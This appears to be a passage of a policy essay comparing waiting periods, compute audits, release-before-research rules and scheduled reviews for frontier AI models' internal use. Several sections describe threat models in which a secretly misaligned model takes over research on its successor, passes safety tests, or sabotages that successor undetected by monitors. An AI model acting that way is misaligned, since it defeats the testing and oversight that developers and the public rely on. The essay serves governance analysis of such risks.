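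However, the wait does remove one drawback of testing early, which is the work staff would otherwise lose while they waited for results. If a company can't use its new model for its most valuable internal work for 14 days anyway, two weeks of tests hold up very little.

The start of the 14-day period is also unclear. Anthropic counts from the end of training, but developers keep training models long after the first usable version exists. A company could declare a version finished, wait 14 days, and then use a later version that is considerably better. It could also release a series of small upgrades internally, none of them "significantly" more capable than the one before.

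### Starting the clock with a fingerprint

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Wang, 2026) proposes a more precise rule. Before anyone inside the company could use a checkpoint for anything except safety testing, the developer would have to file the checkpoint's hash with an auditor and wait a fixed number of calendar days. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. The auditor can therefore check later that staff are using the version that completed the waiting period, without holding a copy that could be stolen.

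Wang suggests starting at 10 days. This could increase to 90 because some problems take longer to surface in more capable models, including problems that appear over very long tasks, in models with memory or among large groups of agents.

A family of models comes under the rule as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. This handles the string of modest upgrades fairly well. Suppose the law counts five points on a capability index as substantial, and each upgrade adds two. The first two upgrades need no wait, but the third does because it is six points above the last model that waited. A company that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty, and models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt.

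The developer could keep training while a checkpoint waited. Wang considered blocking training as well but decided against it, because this would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Developers would also keep improving their methods during a pause, and could make a sudden jump when it ended.

The rule would probably create a rolling lag. If the developer files a checkpoint every day and the wait is 10 days, staff can always use a version that is 10 days old, but nothing newer. An auditor could allow early use of a specific checkpoint in an emergency, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

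The rule sets a minimum time for testing but doesn't require particular tests or set consequences for bad results. A developer could file a hash, run a short set of automated questions and wait out the remaining days. Drug law avoids part of this problem because the FDA can order a clinical hold during its 30-day review. Amodei would similarly let the government use a defined administrative process to block internal use or training that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports this power, though he expects constant disputes over how to use it because risk assessment is still a young science. He considers it better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities.

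### Checking that a company really waits

The auditor would know when the developer filed the hash, but not whether staff had started using the model early. This is the main difficulty with any trigger inside a company. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that outsiders need audited records of the company's computing power even for rules that don't mention computing power. Otherwise, a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored machines.

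Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how such records might work. The company logs who ran each job, on what kind of chip and for how long, and other details such as the model or code. It then sorts the jobs into those that advance AI capabilities and those that don't. Every two weeks or so, it publishes the totals and brief descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not advancing capabilities. An outside auditor checks the result. Dean and Larsen would first put the commitment in the safety framework that California already requires, and later move it somewhere with heavier penalties for false statements, such as the company's financial reports.

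They admit that a company could mislead the auditor by renting computers elsewhere or mislabeling capability research. Even a well-meaning company would be tempted, because the line between capability research and other work is vague. They think extra auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat.

A 6% error would be tolerable for a limit on how much computing power goes into research, but a bigger problem for a waiting period. A company with a million chips could have 60,000 of them doing something other than what it recorded, enough to run a great many copies of a forbidden model. The logs would have to include which model ran on each chip as well as how many chips did research. Whistleblowers would still be important.

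### What 60 days or 14 days would buy

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much Amodei's proposal would slow AI development, which is a separate question from how much testing it would allow. They used the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress might accelerate. They found that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

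The delay is so small mainly because research continues with the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the newest model makes research 2 times as fast as unaided research and the previous model makes it 1.9 times as fast. In 60 days, researchers do 114 days of unaided work instead of 120. Once the wait ends, they can make up the difference in three days. If the newest model instead makes research 4 times as fast and the previous one 2.5 times, they fall 90 days of unaided work behind and need 22.5 days to catch up.

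A waiting period therefore has little effect while AI contributes modestly to research, but the effect grows as each new model becomes much more useful than the last. The loss recurs with every new model, so a 60-day wait can delay research by more than 60 days in total.

Lifland's estimates come from the same group's modelling and are similar. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Because these estimates and Gould and Bostock's rest on closely related models, their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

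Lifland generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's wording covers only models that are significantly more capable, so a real law might achieve less. The underlying forecasts are also very sensitive to assumptions. In *AI Takeoff*, Bodkin (2026) built a variant of the AI Futures model in which AI gets better only slowly at judging whether a promising experimental result has real value. This variant predicts AI that outperforms top experts in February 2029. If judgement improves as fast as in the original model, the date moves to June 2027.

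That 20-month difference is far larger than 126 days. The effect of a wait could vary less than the forecast date, since the runs with and without the wait share most of their assumptions. But the effect depends on how much AI speeds up research, which Bodkin's change directly affects. The 126 days are best read as a rough indication that the delay would be months rather than years.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the point of no return, and that research stops completely during each wait. Anthropic's policy would then delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He chose both assumptions to favour the policy. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of his.

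A limit on research computing power would slow development more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of their proposal, estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate such caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because caps work immediately and waiting periods have more effect in the long term. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had suggested a much longer waiting period in *How to pace the US frontier*, under which only models at least nine months old could help with AI research.

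A waiting period can still give developers time to test a model even if it fails to slow them down. Anthropic's dedicated check of Mythos Preview lasted 24 hours, and Wang's shortest wait would allow ten times as long.

How much a delay would harm the US depends mainly on China. Amodei puts the US lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to ABC News. If Chinese developers kept their current pace, a 126-day delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. But they might slow down too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal if US companies had weaker models and algorithms. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, which a pause of a few months wouldn't remove. That advantage depends on export controls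 continuing to work and on US companies not splitting the computing power too inefficiently among themselves.

### Public release before internal research

A law that delays only a model's release widens the internal-public gap, as *Beware delaying public deployment* warns. Suppose the law postpones the example model's release from July to September, and the developer keeps improving its internal models at the faster pace that METR estimated for Anthropic. The delay would protect the public from the example model for two months, but the lead of the developer's best internal model over its public one would grow by half, from about 8.6 points in July to about 12.9 in September.

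More fundamentally, the essay argues that testing a new model before release may come too late if a secretly misaligned model has taken over the research that produced it. When a company uses one model to build a more capable one, the new model's goals depend heavily on the earlier model's. The new model might be able to pass the tests, and a company with competitors would be under great pressure to release something so useful. Meanwhile, the public and most of the government would have seen only much weaker models, and would have had little reason to act.

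The essay says that rules such as the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act could widen the gap by delaying release. All three have at least some provisions that apply before release, so this criticism fits their release duties better than the laws as a whole. The essay also says that liability could widen the gap, because internal use doesn't harm customers directly. The Hugging Face attack weakens that point, since it led to a lawsuit over testing. The essay presents these views tentatively.

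In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes that no company be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has been using it for at least 90 days. A company could delay release to make the model honest and add safeguards, but in the meantime it could not use the model to build a successor, which Patel considers the most dangerous use.

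He expects the gap to grow without such a rule. To release a model, a company has to build misuse filters and interfaces, make arrangements with cloud providers, and train the model for tasks such as making slides. It needs none of this for its own research. As companies come to care more about reaching superintelligence first than about this year's sales, they will have less reason to do this extra work.

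This rule has the clearest trigger for outside observers of any proposal for internal models, because they can see when the 90 days begin. It could also bring safety testing forward. A company has to release a new model before using it in research, so preparing for release faster lets that research start sooner, though the same incentive could lead the company to rush the tests.

A company could defeat the rule's purpose by releasing a model with a price so high, capacity so low or filters so strict that few people used it. A law would need to require a minimum amount of real use and define how closely the public model must match the internal one. Patel would accept a public version that has extra safeguards and refuses to do advanced AI research, as Fable 5 has safeguards that Mythos 5 lacks. But then 90 days of public use would mostly reveal faults that both versions share, and would provide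 no direct evidence about how the unrestricted version behaves when it does that research.

#### Misuse and irreversible harm

Some models might be too dangerous to release because malicious customers could misuse them. Constantin reports that Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Patel's rule would also bar Anthropic from using those models to build better ones during the pause.

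Patel thinks that is the right result. In his view, the problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. If the company's monitors can't catch the model helping a stranger make a bioweapon, they can't be relied on to catch it sabotaging its successor.

Patel's argument is persuasive about misalignment but less so about misuse. A public service needs a filter that stops strangers from getting help with a pathogen, but the filter matters much less when the only users are a few hundred vetted researchers with no interest in pathogens. A model could therefore be unsafe to release but reasonably safe to use internally. The argument is strongest when the same weakness causes both problems, for instance if monitors can't understand the model's reasoning.

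*Beware delaying public deployment* concedes part of this. It estimates that the risk of catastrophic misuse from models like Mythos is quite low, but accepts that delaying public release of the first model with a more than negligible risk probably makes people safer in the short term. It argues that the effect over the following years is less clear, because public use also reveals risks gradually and gives more defenders access to the same tools. It acknowledges that defence is harder in biology than in cybersecurity, though model refusals can help without hampering defenders much.

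A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers within minutes, but it can't undo an attack that someone has already carried out with the model's help. An agency could reasonably allow an exception for a model with a well-documented danger of enabling such attacks. The exception would have to restrict research use as well, or companies would have a reason to describe their best models as too dangerous to release.

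#### Copying by rivals

Public release also lets competitors use a model in their own research or train their models on its answers. The AI Futures essay describes this as plausibly the biggest disadvantage of release, because it speeds up AI development generally and shrinks the leader's advantage, but its guess is that the benefits are still greater.

Patel's suggestion that public models refuse requests for frontier AI research addresses only the first kind of copying. A rival can learn a lot from ordinary answers about mathematics or programming, which a useful product has to keep giving. Limits on suspicious accounts would help, but a company can't take back answers that a rival has already collected. A limited release would reduce the copying, but according to the essay it probably lacks most of the benefits of a public one.

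The essay also notes that using a model internally first can help developers assess its alignment. It suggests they do this on less consequential work than automated AI research. Anthropic's 14-day policy is similar in that it allows other internal work.

### Reviews of the whole company on fixed dates

A calendar trigger avoids the question of when training ends or internal use begins. The regulator knows the date in advance, and the company can't postpone the review by postponing a launch. SB 1047 included one, an annual independent audit starting in 2026. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) supports a looser version in which developers disclose test results, risks and incidents on an ongoing basis.

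The evidence can cover more than one model's results. METR's assessments, for example, covered how well companies monitored their agents. Repeating such an investigation for every new checkpoint would be awkward, but a company's monitoring system doesn't change completely from one model to the next.

Reviews held on fixed dates leave a gap between a new model's introduction and its first review. If a model is equally likely to enter internal use on any day of the quarter, staff will have used it for an average of six and a half weeks, and for as long as 13, when a quarterly review begins. A developer could also introduce its most capable model the day after a review, or switch on extra monitoring just before one. Some banks do something similar when they reduce their borrowing for a few days at the end of each quarter, when they report their balance sheets. To prevent this, reviewers would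 have to examine records from the whole period, and perhaps arrive unannounced.

Reviews also take skilled people. An evaluator repeating METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic every quarter at four companies would need about ten full-time specialists, who would have barely two weeks between reviews. Annual reviews with short quarterly updates would be more realistic at first.

Amodei's embedded evaluators could cover the time between reviews. They would have roughly the same access as employees, so they might notice a new model within days and check whether a waiting period was genuine. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators voluntarily, and Lifland supports making them compulsory. But an evaluator who works beside the same people for years may become reluctant to criticise them. Evaluators also depend on the company for access unless a law guarantees it.

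### What changes for the example model

The table compares these rules with a pure release trigger, under which the developer finishes its main alignment tests on 30 June and releases the model to the public on 1 July. The version for staff use is ready on 1 March, and the developer files a hash of it that day. For the quarterly review, outside evaluators start on 31 March and take 20 business days.

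| Rule | Main alignment tests finish | Change | Staff use before then | Model can help build its successor from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release trigger | 30 June | None | Four months | 1 March |
| Assessment before internal use (SB 1047, Amodei) | 28 February | Four months earlier | None | 1 March |
| Amodei's 60-day wait alone | 30 June | None | Four months, but no capability research in the first two | 30 April |
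| Wang's rule, 10 days | 11 March | About three and a half months earlier | None | 11 March |
| Wang's rule, 90 days | 30 May | One month earlier | None | 30 May |
| Patel's rule, with the release still in July | 30 June | None | Four months of other work | 29 September |
| Quarterly review | About 27 April | Two months earlier | Eight weeks | 1 March |

The rows for Wang's rule assume that the developer spends the whole wait testing. The tests end later with a 90-day wait than with a 10-day one, but this doesn't expose anyone to an untested model because staff can't use it in the meantime. The rule would also need to cover release. Read literally, it stops only internal use, so with a 90-day wait the company's partners could start using the model on 1 May, a month before its own engineers.

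Patel's rule leaves the tests in June only if the company doesn't change its plans in response. If the company brought the public release forward three months to 1 April, it would have to finish its tests in March, and it could use the model in capability research from 30 June, three months earlier than under its original plan.

Whether a longer wait is worthwhile depends on what the company loses by waiting. In the earlier calculation, the February tests cost $3 million and were worth $7 million to the developer and the public together. Suppose each day of waiting costs the company another $0.3 million because staff keep using the old model instead of the more valuable new one. A 10-day wait brings the total cost to $6 million, so it is still worthwhile. A 90-day wait brings it to $30 million, and the tests would have to reduce the chance of $5 billion in harm by 0.0056 to justify that,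 instead of by 0.001 as in the original example.

Those figures are invented, but they suggest starting with a short wait and lengthening it for models that are much more dangerous or harder to test. Wang's range of 10 to 90 days allows for that. Who decides the length would then matter a great deal, because the company loses money every day it waits, while most of the benefit goes to people outside it.
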